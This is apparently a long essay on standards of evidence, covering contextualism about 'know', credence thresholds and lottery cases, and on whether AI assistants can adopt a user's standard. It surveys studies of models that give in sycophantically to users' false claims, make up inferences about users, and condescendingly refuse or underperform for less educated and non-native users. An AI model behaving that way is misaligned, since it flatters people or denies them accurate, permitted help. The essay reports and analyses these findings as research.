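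These theories apply most easily when everyone in the conversation accepts the same standard. DeRose saw a problem when they don't. Suppose Ruth tells Omar over dinner "I know this works", and he answers "No, you don't." She is using a threshold of 0.80 and he is using 0.95. DeRose discussed several possible answers in "Single Scoreboard Semantics" (2004), including these:

- Each speaker's own standard governs what that speaker says. Ruth and Omar are then both right and don't disagree at all, although they certainly think they do.
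- The higher standard wins, which lets any sceptic take away other people's knowledge by being fussy.
- The most reasonable standard for the conversation wins, whatever the speakers have in mind.
- Ruth's claim is true if she meets both standards, false if she meets neither, and neither true nor false if she meets only one.

DeRose leaned towards the last of these. On that view, if the evidence makes the claim 85% likely, "Ruth knows this works" would be neither true nor false at that dinner.

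Invariantists think that "know" has the same standard in every conversation. They agree that the husband would be wrong to say "I know it'll be open" when the cheque might bounce, but many of them think the claim could be improper even if it were true. Patrick Rysiew argued in 2001 that claiming to know something also suggests that the speaker can rule out whatever doubts are under discussion. The husband can't rule out a change of hours, so claiming knowledge would be misleading even if he has it. Similarly, a man who ate all the biscuits would be telling the truth if he said he ate some of them, but he would mislead his listeners.

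DeRose had two replies. First, the husband says that he doesn't know, rather than just avoiding saying "I know", and his statement is false if the invariantist is right. It is harder to explain why a false statement sounds right than why a true one sounds wrong. (Rysiew answers that people hear the true point the husband is getting across, that he can't rule out a change of hours.) Second, DeRose appealed to the popular idea that people should assert only what they know. If that is right, and people need stronger evidence to assert something when more is at stake, it seems to follow that they also need stronger evidence to know it.

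Both theories imply that ordinary speakers are confused. Invariantists must say that careful people often deny knowing things they know, and contextualists that people see a contradiction between "she knows" and "she doesn't know" when there may not be one. It isn't obvious which confusion is more likely.

### What a lottery ticket shows about thresholds

Knowledge seems to require more than a high enough credence in something true. Suppose Omar has one of 1,001 lottery tickets, and it loses. Before the draw, his credence that it would lose should have been about 0.999, well above his threshold of 0.95. Most people say he still didn't know it would lose. If he had known, he would have had no reason to keep the ticket.

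Suppose Omar reads last night's football score in a newspaper that misprints one score in 500. His credence in the score should be about 0.998, slightly lower than for the ticket. Yet most people would say he knows the score, provided it is correct. Because the case that seems to be knowledge has the lower credence, any threshold low enough to count it as knowledge would also count the ticket.

One common explanation is that the newspaper's report depends on the actual score. If the score had been different, the paper would probably have printed a different one. Omar's belief about his ticket rests only on the odds, and he would have believed the same thing if he had been holding the winning ticket. Philosophers disagree about whether this explanation is complete. John Hawthorne points out in *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004) that the problem also affects ordinary claims. Someone who says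 she knows that she won't be able to afford a safari this year seems to be claiming to know that she won't win the lottery.

Belief is easier to fit to a threshold than knowledge is. Dorst observes that "I think her ticket will lose" sounds natural, and that we can say someone thinks the dog is outside but doesn't know it. He therefore presents his formula as a theory of belief.

The same problem can come up with remedies. Suppose researchers have tested 100 herbal sleep remedies and found 97 useless, but nobody has tested the one Ruth takes. Omar could reasonably have a credence of 0.97 that it is useless. But it would be strange for him to say he knows it is useless, since he has learned nothing about this particular remedy. As with the blue company's 90% share of the buses, the evidence is only a statistic about similar cases, and a threshold doesn't reflect that.

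### What an assistant could say to Ruth and Omar

Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.85 that a supplement works, based on studies of it. Suppose also that the supplement does work, since nobody can know something false.

| View | What it could tell Ruth (0.80) | What it could tell Omar (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold for belief depends on how someone weighs truth against error | "The chance is 85%, which is enough for you to believe it." | "The chance is 85%, so you'd do better to suspend judgement." |
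| Uniqueness about credence | "The evidence supports 85%." | The same |
| Permissivism about credence | "I'd say 85%, but a reasonable person could say something a bit different." | The same |
| Contextualism about "know" | "It's known to work." | "It isn't known to work." |
| Invariantism about "know" | One verdict, whichever the fixed standard supports | The same verdict, perhaps with "you may want to check further" |

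The answers in the first row are about what Ruth and Omar may believe, so they don't justify the assistant in calling the claim known in its own voice. A defender of uniqueness who applied the thesis to outright belief as well as credence would reject these answers, because only one response to the evidence Ruth and Omar share could be right. But the assistant couldn't work out from the thesis alone whose response was right.

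Contextualism is the only view in the table on which the two verdicts could both be true, and whether they are depends on which standard governs each conversation. The assistant is a speaker too. If its own threshold is 0.90 and DeRose's preferred answer is correct, "it's known to work" is neither true nor false when the assistant says it to Ruth, because 0.85 meets her standard but not the assistant's. "It isn't known to work" is true when the assistant says it to Omar, because 0.85 is below both standards. Lewis's rule about attention adds another difficulty, because a good answer to Ruth would mention that people often sleep better without any treatment. Once the assistant has mentioned this, neither of them can properly ignore it. Unless the evidence rules it out as an explanation of the results, the assistant can no longer truthfully tell her that the claim is known.

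The usual version of permissivism doesn't let the assistant give Ruth and Omar different probabilities. Horowitz notes that several permissivists, including Kelly and Schoenfield, allow different people to respond differently to the same evidence but don't allow one person several responses. If the assistant is a single reasoner with a single set of priors, it has to give Ruth and Omar the same figure, even if it thinks they are both being reasonable.

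A developer could answer that each conversation is a separate reasoner with its own priors. But if those priors came from the user, the assistant would be repeating Ruth's own starting point to her as a second opinion. The assistant would also still have to account for the recovery rates. If 40 in 100 people sleep better without the supplement, it can't give a randomly chosen user's improvement a likelihood ratio of 3 in any conversation.

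## Can an assistant tell what standard a user holds?

Even if Ruth and Omar are both entitled to their thresholds, an assistant has to know what those thresholds are before it can use them. Psychologists have found that people often don't apply one standard to everything, which makes their thresholds harder to identify.

### How people's standards shift

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants for whom this was bad news waited longer before they accepted the result.

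The psychologist Dan Gilbert described this experiment in a newspaper article, which Decision Science News quotes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. He also described a second experiment, in which participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. If they liked him, they kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, but if they disliked him, they stopped after a few.

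Some of the extra caution about the test strip may have been sensible. Most people expect to be healthy, so the bad news was also more surprising, and a surprising result is worth checking again. The participants who judged the student are harder to defend, because disliking someone is a poor reason to need less evidence about him.

Standards also vary with the subject. McPhetres and Zuckerman (2017), in *Religious People Endorse Different Standards of Evidence*, ran three studies with 702 participants in total. They asked how many more times an effect attributed to either scientific methods or God would have to be repeated before the participant could be certain of it. Religious participants asked for fewer repetitions when the effect was attributed to prayer than when it was attributed to science, and fewer than nonreligious participants did for prayer. Nonreligious participants asked for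 about the same number in both cases.

A later replication, *Religiosity Predicts Evidentiary Standards*, found that nonreligious people shift their standards too, although they had looked more consistent in the original study. It repeated the original question and added another about how many failed repetitions it would take to reject the claim. This time the religious participants treated religious and scientific claims alike, while the nonreligious ones needed less evidence to reject a religious claim than a scientific one. Lobato, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *religious people show a general tendency towards credulity compared to nonreligious people* that they had tested only fictitious claims and only one kind of evidence, repetitions of an effect.

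People may also change which kinds of evidence they accept. *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science* found, across three studies with 707 participants, that people mostly gave evidence and explanation as their reasons for belief, whatever the subject. But when the researchers brought up religion, participants became more willing to accept other reasons, such as that a belief encourages people to be good, that their loved ones hold it, or that it feels true. *Non‐Scientific Criteria for Belief Sustain Counter‐Scientific Beliefs* found a similar difference between groups of Americans. Those who accept evolution emphasised empirical evidence and scientific consensus, while creationists also accepted the Bible, religious authority and "knowledge of the heart".

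On the other hand, people do seem to have some general habits. Garrett and Weeks (2017), in *Epistemic beliefs' role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation*, used large, nationally representative surveys of Americans to measure three of them:

- how far people rely on intuition to decide what is true
- how much they want their beliefs to fit the empirical evidence
- how far they think that politics determines what counts as a fact

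*How Epistemic Beliefs about Climate Change Predict Climate Change Conspiracy Beliefs* summarises results in which people who relied more on their gut feelings were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, such as those about the Moon landing. So were people who thought that the powerful decide what is true. People who valued evidence more were less likely to believe conspiracy theories and more likely to accept that humans are changing the climate. *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* says such attitudes form in childhood and adolescence and then stay relatively stable, though not fixed.

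These findings are compatible. Ruth could trust stories more than Omar does on average, and both could still be stricter about claims they dislike. An assistant that knew how much each of them usually trusts stories might predict their reactions to an unfamiliar claim fairly well. It would probably do worst on the claims they care about most, where a wrong guess matters more.

### When a changing standard is reasonable

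A person can reasonably ask for more evidence for one claim than for another. Thompson and Radell (2021) point out in *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* that an implausible treatment should need more evidence before anyone believes that it has an effect. Someone who follows this advice may be applying the same threshold and weights to every claim, and only starting from a lower credence in the implausible ones.

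Suppose three people call an effect real when their credence in it reaches 0.95 and reject it when their credence falls to 0.05. They agree that each successful repetition has a likelihood ratio of 3 and each failure a ratio of 1/3.

| Starting credence | Successes needed to accept | Failures needed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 1 |

All three have the same standard, but they would give very different answers to McPhetres and Zuckerman's question. So the religious participants may have asked for fewer repetitions because they already thought prayer worked, not because they had lowered their standard.

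This explanation fits only half of the later results, though. If starting credences alone explained the results, religious participants should have needed fewer successes to accept a claim about prayer and more failures to reject it. They needed fewer successes but about the same number of failures. Nonreligious participants needed fewer failures to reject the claims about prayer, but not more successes to accept them. The studies may have failed to detect some real differences, or people may use different standards for accepting and rejecting claims.

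An assistant that watched Ruth and Omar would have the same difficulty as these researchers. If Omar keeps asking for more evidence about herbal remedies, he may have a high threshold, or he may know that most of them have done badly in trials.

### Isolated demands for rigor

The blogger Scott Alexander uses "isolated demands for rigor" to describe cases where someone applies a strict test only to claims they want to reject. His essay, recorded by the Slate Star Codex Podcast (2019), opens with a passage by the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step into the same river twice because the river is always changing. Perry imagines someone claiming an ox that Heraclitus had bought, arguing that the animal has changed and so isn't the one he paid for. Perry suggests that Heraclitus would quickly come up with a more practical view of identity.

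Alexander worries about a Heraclitus who enriches himself by using the argument on his neighbours' oxen but never on his own. If he applied it to everyone, it would abolish property, and people would see at once that something was wrong with it.

An assistant can spot an isolated demand by looking at how the same person treats similar claims. Omar wants randomised trials for the herbal supplement. If he is also certain, after a week of good sleep, that giving up cheese stopped his nightmares, his demand for trials isn't a general standard. He may still be right about the supplement, because an isolated demand can be a good test that someone applies unfairly.

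An assistant that copies the standard a user applies to one claim may copy a bias. Suppose Ruth likes her supplement. She says it is known to work once she is 80% confident that it does, but she wants to be 95% confident before she accepts that it damages the liver. If the assistant is 85% confident of both claims and copies her standards, it will tell her that the supplement is known to work and isn't known to damage the liver.

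Those thresholds would be hard to justify by what is at stake. If she wrongly accepts that the supplement is harmful, she gives up something that might have helped her sleep, but if she wrongly rejects that claim, she may injure her liver. If the second mistake is four times as bad as the first, the formula *a* / (*a* + *b*) gives a threshold of 0.20, so she should act on the warning at any credence above that.

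The assistant can't avoid this problem by collecting more examples of how Ruth reacts. If it averages the two thresholds, it gets 0.875, which she doesn't use for either claim. If it learns a separate threshold for each kind of claim, it will reproduce the bias more accurately.

A standard that Ruth states in general terms would work better. Suppose she writes "call something known if you're at least 80% sure" before she asks about any particular claim. If the assistant were 85% sure that the supplement damages the liver, it would tell her this is known, whether or not she wanted to hear it. The assistant might apply her standard more evenly than she would.

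### Whether models follow the standards users state

A user can state a standard in custom instructions, but the assistant can only adopt it if it follows them. In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) built a tool that looks for cases where a model breaks a user's custom instructions. They started with 115 instructions from the Reddit collection behind the Epistemic Alignment Framework and removed role-play and attempts to get around safety measures, which left 65 about how the model should find or present information.

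For each instruction, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 Mini, acted as the auditor. It gave the instruction to another model, GPT-5 Chat, and held conversations with it, adapting its questions to the answers. If an answer seemed to break the instruction, the auditor flagged the conversation for a person to review.

The auditor flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the instructions. Two experts then checked the flagged conversations. Both saw a real violation in only 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.38, so even experts can't always tell whether a model has done what a user asked.

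These figures don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to make it fail. In one case, the instruction called for Australian spelling, but the model supplied some American spellings that the auditor had requested word for word, which few users would complain about.

Two patterns in the confirmed violations matter more for standards of evidence. The model often broke complicated instructions, such as one user's rule to give short answers to questions in brackets and full answers to all others. It also followed the latest message when that conflicted with a standing instruction. One user had asked for concise answers, but the model wrote three paragraphs when the auditor requested them.

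When a user's messages conflict about length, it is usually right to follow the latest one, since people know when they want a longer answer. But a later question can conflict with a user's standard of evidence by accident. Omar might tell the assistant to count only randomised trials and then ask a month later, "What do people find helps with jet lag?" He may want people's experiences this time, or he may have worded the question loosely and still expect trials. An assistant that always followed the latest message would drop his standard without telling him.

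Clark, Bai and Mitra describe violations of instructions about format, length and spelling, although some of the instructions they tested covered uncertainty and when to decline to answer. A direct test would give the model a threshold, ask it about many claims, and compare its verdicts with the probabilities it reports. If a model reports a probability of 85% for a claim and labels it known for a user who asked for 95%, it hasn't followed the instruction.

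### Keeping a user's belief separate from the facts

To report whether a claim passes Ruth's test, an assistant has to track what she accepts while also working out what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of questions that tests a simpler version of this skill by checking whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even if X is false.

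Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the published results of a study, which cover 13,000 questions. The researchers first tested 15 models and later extended the study to 24. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user stated it in the first person. For older models, the figure was 38.6%. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

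The models did much better with other people's beliefs. When the question was about what "Mary believes", the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate for false beliefs than for true ones, compared with 15.5% for the older models. So the newer models can represent a false belief but often fail to do so when the person they are talking to holds it.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested 10 models on 1,000 statements, half of them false, using "I believe" and 17 variants that replaced "believe" with another expression. With "I believe", the models' accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements than for true ones.

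How accurately the models acknowledged what users said also depended on how confident the users claimed to be. The five largest models were right at least 73% of the time when the user claimed to be anywhere from 0% to 80% confident, whether the statement was true or false. When the user claimed to be 100% confident of a false statement, these models' accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points. This complicates setting a threshold, because the models were least accurate when users were most certain.

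Nguyen and Salim think that the models confuse two tasks and check whether the statement is true when the user has asked only about the belief. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this. Where it included a fact-check, they answered correctly for 25.1% of the false statements, against 75.8% where it didn't. The wording of a question could have affected both the reasoning and the answer, so Nguyen and Salim also tried changing the instructions. These were the results for false statements, averaged over four expressions of belief, such as "I think" and "I am certain":

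| Instruction about fact-checking | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Required | 37.2% |
| Permitted | 56.8% |
| Forbidden | 80.7% |

So the models could do most of the task once they knew what it was. But developers couldn't just forbid fact-checking, because under the middle position the assistant also has to give Ruth its own conclusion about the supplement. Nguyen and Salim warn that an instruction that stops unwanted corrections could also stop corrections that users need. It might help if the assistant dealt with the two questions one at a time, or wrote itself a note in the third person, such as "this user counts friends' stories as evidence", but neither study tested either idea.

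Nguyen and Salim tested only open-weight models, so the leading commercial models may behave differently. They also tested only single messages. KaBLE is easier than an assistant's task would be, because its user states the belief in the sentence before the question, whereas people rarely state their standards of evidence.

### Inferring a standard from what the user says

Suppose Ruth says only "My friend slept better on this, so I know it works." At least three different people could have said that:

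| Credence before the story | Likelihood ratio she gives the story | Credence after the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 1.7 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The first user gives a friend's story far too much weight. The second was already fairly confident, perhaps for good reasons she hasn't mentioned, and treats the story as the weak evidence it is. The third also gives the story little weight, but says "know" when she thinks the chance is 50%. Each would need a different answer, and the assistant can't tell from one sentence which user it is talking to.

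More remarks from Ruth would help the assistant infer her standard if she used the same weights and threshold for every claim, but the psychology suggests she may not. The assistant could also ask her. It would often learn more from one question than from a long record of her conversations, although people don't always follow the standards they describe.

Language models can infer a lot about people from what they write. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research in which models inferred sensitive personal details from users' text and images, and other work on inferring personality traits from free-form conversations with chatbots. So an assistant might pick up real signs of how much evidence a user wants. But models also infer things they have no evidence for.

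Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often this happens. They created 150 fictional users and gave 12 models three facts about each one, such as an occupation and a hobby. The models then had to do six tasks for each user, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four categories:

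- grounded claims, which restated one of the three facts
- reasonable claims, which were one common-sense step away from the facts
- stereotypes, which relied on the user's occupation or social group
- fabrications, which had no basis in the facts

The last two categories made up 41.6% of the claims on average, ranging from 35.1% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 48.7% for the worst, Qwen3-8B. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. A human annotator checked 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

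Some of the tasks encouraged the model to make things up. Three facts are not enough to describe a stranger's home, and 57.8% of the claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27.0% for birthday gifts, where the model could use the person's hobbies. The task closest to inferring a standard of evidence is probably the one that asked what stressed the user most, since both concern something in the user's mind that she may never have mentioned. In that task, 39.8% of the claims were unsupported. But none of the tasks asked about standards of evidence, and a model might do better or worse at inferring them.

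The four categories help sort what an assistant could conclude from Ruth's remark about her friend. "She has heard a success story" is grounded, and "she takes the story seriously" is probably reasonable. "She never went to university, so a story will satisfy her" is a stereotype, as is "he's an engineer, so he'll want data." Religious participants asked for less evidence about prayer on average, but an assistant that applied this average to one religious user would also be stereotyping.

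Models made far fewer mistakes when Sun and colleagues asked them directly to list what they could infer and to link each inference to evidence, with the judge rejecting only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences. This may be partly because a model can keep such a list short and safe, whereas a dating profile needs details. Still, the result suggests an assistant should have to write down its guess about a user's standard, and the reason for it, before using that guess.

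It would also help if assistants could identify which of their guesses are reliable. Sun and colleagues asked each model to check its own claims. The models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to be the ones whose answers the judge found to have the most (a correlation of −0.60), but with only 12 models, this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −0.90 to +0.06). For most of the models, the self-checks were still fairly good at identifying that model's worst answers. A developer could therefore use self-checks to filter a model's guesses, but shouldn't choose a model because its self-checks report fewer unsupported claims.

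A wrong guess can also last. In a small pilot with two fictional users and eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5's store of inferred attributes grew from about 18 to 125. In the second round it inferred that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and it kept this attribute even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep earlier attributes, so the growth isn't surprising, but Sun and colleagues never saw a model withdraw an inference because the user had contradicted it. An assistant that inferred early on that Ruth was satisfied with stories might still be using that guess after she had started asking about trials.

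Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred from evidence, or generated without evidence. With those labels, an assistant could apply the standards Ruth had stated and treat the rest as guesses to check with her.

### When models react to who the user seems to be

Some models have changed their answers in response to signs of who the user is, without being asked to. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, which their developers have since replaced. They put a short biography of a user before each multiple-choice question and compared the model's answers with those it gave without one. The questions were 1,000 from science exams and the 817 in TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions.

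On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers. The differences were smaller on the science questions, where GPT-4's drop in accuracy for less educated users wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.61% without a biography. In one refusal it said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it knew the answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users.

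But few people introduce themselves with a biography, and a language model wrote many of the ones used here, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit were probably caricatures. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) used more natural material. The researchers had 124 people with different native languages write 12,519 prompts for the same set of tasks, and gave their prompts to five models. The differences between native and non-native speakers were small. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. When judging how positive a food review was, the models did better for non-native speakers.

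When Reusens and colleagues told the models which users were native speakers, the gap on the objective tasks grew, and all five models did significantly better for the native speakers. When they swapped the labels, only two models still did better for the native speakers. So the label had an effect separate from how people wrote. An assistant that stores "non-native speaker" or "easily convinced" in a user's profile could create a difference that the user's messages wouldn't have caused.

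Newer research suggests that the problem persists. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing affected models' answers in medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. When asked factual questions about politics, the models gave older users more conservative answers and younger users more liberal ones. Sun and colleagues also cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which models kept stereotyped assumptions about users even when the users had explicitly told them otherwise.

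None of the users in these experiments had asked for different treatment, so the results are mainly evidence against an assistant inferring a user's standard. If Omar writes "count only randomised trials", the assistant can do so without guessing his education or age.

Stated standards can have the same problem, because the assistant can also infer something about the user from the wording. "If it worked for someone I know, that's good enough for me" and "I assign anecdotal reports a likelihood ratio of 3" are both about how much weight to give anecdotes, but they suggest very different speakers. An assistant might correctly report whether the evidence for a supplement meets each speaker's standard and still estimate its chances of working less carefully for the first speaker.

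## Does adapting to a user turn into agreeing with the user?

In principle, an assistant can adopt a user's standard without adopting the user's conclusions. Omar counts only randomised trials as evidence, but he is certain that giving up cheese stopped his nightmares. Suppose a few other people tell similar stories and nobody has run a trial. If Omar asks whether cheese is known to cause nightmares, an assistant using his standard has to say no. If it says yes, it has adopted his conclusion instead of his standard.

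So the crux is whether trained models keep the two apart. Here is what two kinds of assistant would say about cheese to four different users:

| What counts for the user | What the user thinks | Assistant that adopts the standard | Assistant that agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Cheese causes nightmares | "Known" | "Known" |
| Stories | It doesn't | "Known" | "Not known" |
| Only trials | Cheese causes nightmares | "Not known" | "Known" |
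| Only trials | It doesn't | "Not known" | "Not known" |

The two assistants give the same answers in the first and last rows. Ruth and Omar are in those rows when they ask about the supplement, because Ruth trusts stories and likes the supplement, while Omar wants trials and doubts it. A developer who tested an assistant on both would see its verdict change and might conclude that it had adapted to their standards, even if it had only agreed with each of them. To tell the difference, the developer would need to test the assistant on users from the middle rows.

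Several experiments from 2026 address this question indirectly. They vary who the user is, what the user believes or what the assistant's memory contains, but not the user's standard of evidence. Still, they show how strongly models tend to agree with users when they have information about them.

### Matching feelings and matching beliefs

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish two things that people often call sycophancy. Affective alignment concerns feelings and tone, as when an assistant sympathises with Ruth about her bad nights. Epistemic alignment concerns beliefs, as when it accepts her assumptions or gives up its own position. An assistant could show a lot of affective alignment without any epistemic alignment.

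The study covered nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. GPT-4o wrote 500 short personas from randomly chosen traits, such as age, education, income and agreeableness. Each model answered the same prompts with and without a random persona, and had no instructions about how to use it. GPT-4o mini judged which of the two answers showed more of a given quality. A result of 50% means the persona made no difference.

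The first two tests used 250 requests for personal advice and 250 moral disputes from a Reddit forum, in which other users had judged the person asking to be at fault. These were the averages across the nine models:

| How often the answer with a persona had more of this quality | Personal advice | Moral disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Suggestive, less directive language | 70.0% | 68.3% |
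| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Responsibility placed on the user | Not measured | 50.3% |

The models became gentler in both tests, but they didn't become more willing to excuse people in the moral disputes. In the advice test, they questioned the user's framing more often when they had a persona. Kelley and Riedl interpret this as greater independence and suggest that the persona gives the model material for a diagnosis. But an advice question may contain no claim to resist. For example, one question in the test asks how to prevent buyer's remorse. A model that replies by discussing the persona's anxious temperament has changed the framing, but it hasn't shown that it would contradict a false belief.

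In the third test, each model defended a position in a debate, and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed. The model's answer was more "open" to the user's view with a persona than without one 70.4% of the time on average, and 72.6% of the time when the user disagreed. Personas that seemed to want validation got more open answers than the others. Replacing the persona with a passage about Washington, DC, had no such effect in the one model that Kelley and Riedl checked, so the effect didn't come from the extra text.

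However, their instructions to the judge defined an open answer as one with more hedging, questions and acknowledgements. In the advice test, they had counted hedging as affective. The debate result may therefore be the same softening of tone seen in the advice test, and it doesn't show that any model changed its position.

A longer version of the debate measured changes of mind. One model, Qwen3 235B, played both sides for ten rounds, and the defender was free to reconsider if it found the arguments compelling. Telling the defender about its opponent's persona didn't make it switch sides significantly more often; if anything, it switched less (*p* = 0.07). But when the opponent also argued from personal experience, the odds of switching were about 2.4 times as high (coefficient 0.87). Personal pleas had a larger effect in a set of scenarios about long-term goals, where the odds that the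 model would abandon the goal and endorse what the user wanted at that moment were about 4.6 times as high (coefficient 1.53).

The personal rebuttals come fairly close to our question because they change the kind of evidence presented. In a debate about whether biofuel is a sustainable way to cut carbon emissions, what happened to one debater's family is almost no evidence either way, and in this case the opponent had made the experiences up. A model that changes its position in response to such stories is either giving anecdotes too much weight or trying to please the person telling them, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

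Kelley and Riedl also used 999 multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy from MMLU-Pro, a standard test of knowledge. Before the model answered, the user claimed to strongly believe one of the wrong answers. This lowered average accuracy by 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. When the user also had a persona, accuracy fell by 15 and 16 points. Personas had no systematic effect on how often the models chose the user's wrong answer, and Mistral Small chose it less often on the law questions with a persona (57.2%, down from 67.8%).

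On factual questions, the harm came from the user's stated opinion, and the user's identity added almost nothing to it. This is somewhat encouraging for people who want assistants to adapt, but a random persona is a weak test because it is unrelated to the opinion that follows and so doesn't help the model predict what the user would like to hear.

### When the profile fits the user

Real profiles can have a much larger effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 students at US colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal disputes, also adapted from Reddit posts where other users had found the writer to be in the wrong. Each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only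 if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

The models answered with no context, with a student's actual conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations:

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
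| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT 5.1 was the clearest exception. Llama 4 Scout was an exception only for memory profiles, perhaps because it built them poorly. It also produced gibberish with many of the longer conversations, so Jain and colleagues had to leave those out.

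Knowing the user can't explain all of these increases. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised the rate by 5 to 15 points in three of the models, and a model that understood a student's personality better wasn't significantly more sycophantic. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have affected responses more than anything in the profiles did. If so, the result suggests that telling a model to adapt can make it more sycophantic, regardless of what it knows about the user.

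How well the model understood a student's views did matter in a second task. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the explanations reflected their own politics. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference overall. But students rated the explanations up to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, when the model could guess those views accurately.

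In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) directly tested the fit between profile and user. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 fictional users, each containing a claim that a good answer might need to correct or qualify. A grader counted "inappropriate agreement" when a model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged, so agreeing with a user who was right didn't count against the model. People's judgements matched the grader's on more than 90% of the examples they checked.

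Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Using another user's profile changed the rate very little. The rate rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

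This helps explain why Kelley and Riedl's random personas had no systematic effect on factual questions. A profile seems to make a model agree more with the user only if it fits what the user is saying. In Ruth's case, a profile that describes her as fond of herbal remedies would be riskier than one that gives only her age and job.

Fit can't explain everything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a long conversation with a different fictional user also raised inappropriate agreement slightly, while a long series of mathematics, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points. Jain and colleagues, however, had found increases after unrelated conversations. The two teams used different kinds of filler and mostly different models, and a model's responses may remain more critical after a series of technical questions.

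Users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement also received more inappropriate agreement. Before the researchers added any profile, the average rate was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for those most open to disagreement. A user's openness to correction is not a standard of evidence, but a model that confused the two would agree most with the people least likely to notice its mistakes.

### What memory systems keep

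Assistants that remember users across conversations usually store short notes instead of whole transcripts. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark that tests how this affects later answers. A simulated user first discusses a misconception with an assistant. The model then answers a multiple-choice question on the subject, given either the full conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it. The researchers count how often the model picks the answer the misconception suggests when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

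Notes did more harm than transcripts, especially on moral questions. GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer on 5.7% of these questions when it had the full transcript, but on 18.1% to 41.2% when it had notes, depending on the memory system. With Mem0, the worst system, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%.

The main reason seems to be that the notes recorded the user's claim but left out the assistant's correction. With Mem0 on moral questions, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with short summaries of what both sides had said, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the system was no worse at recalling facts about users.

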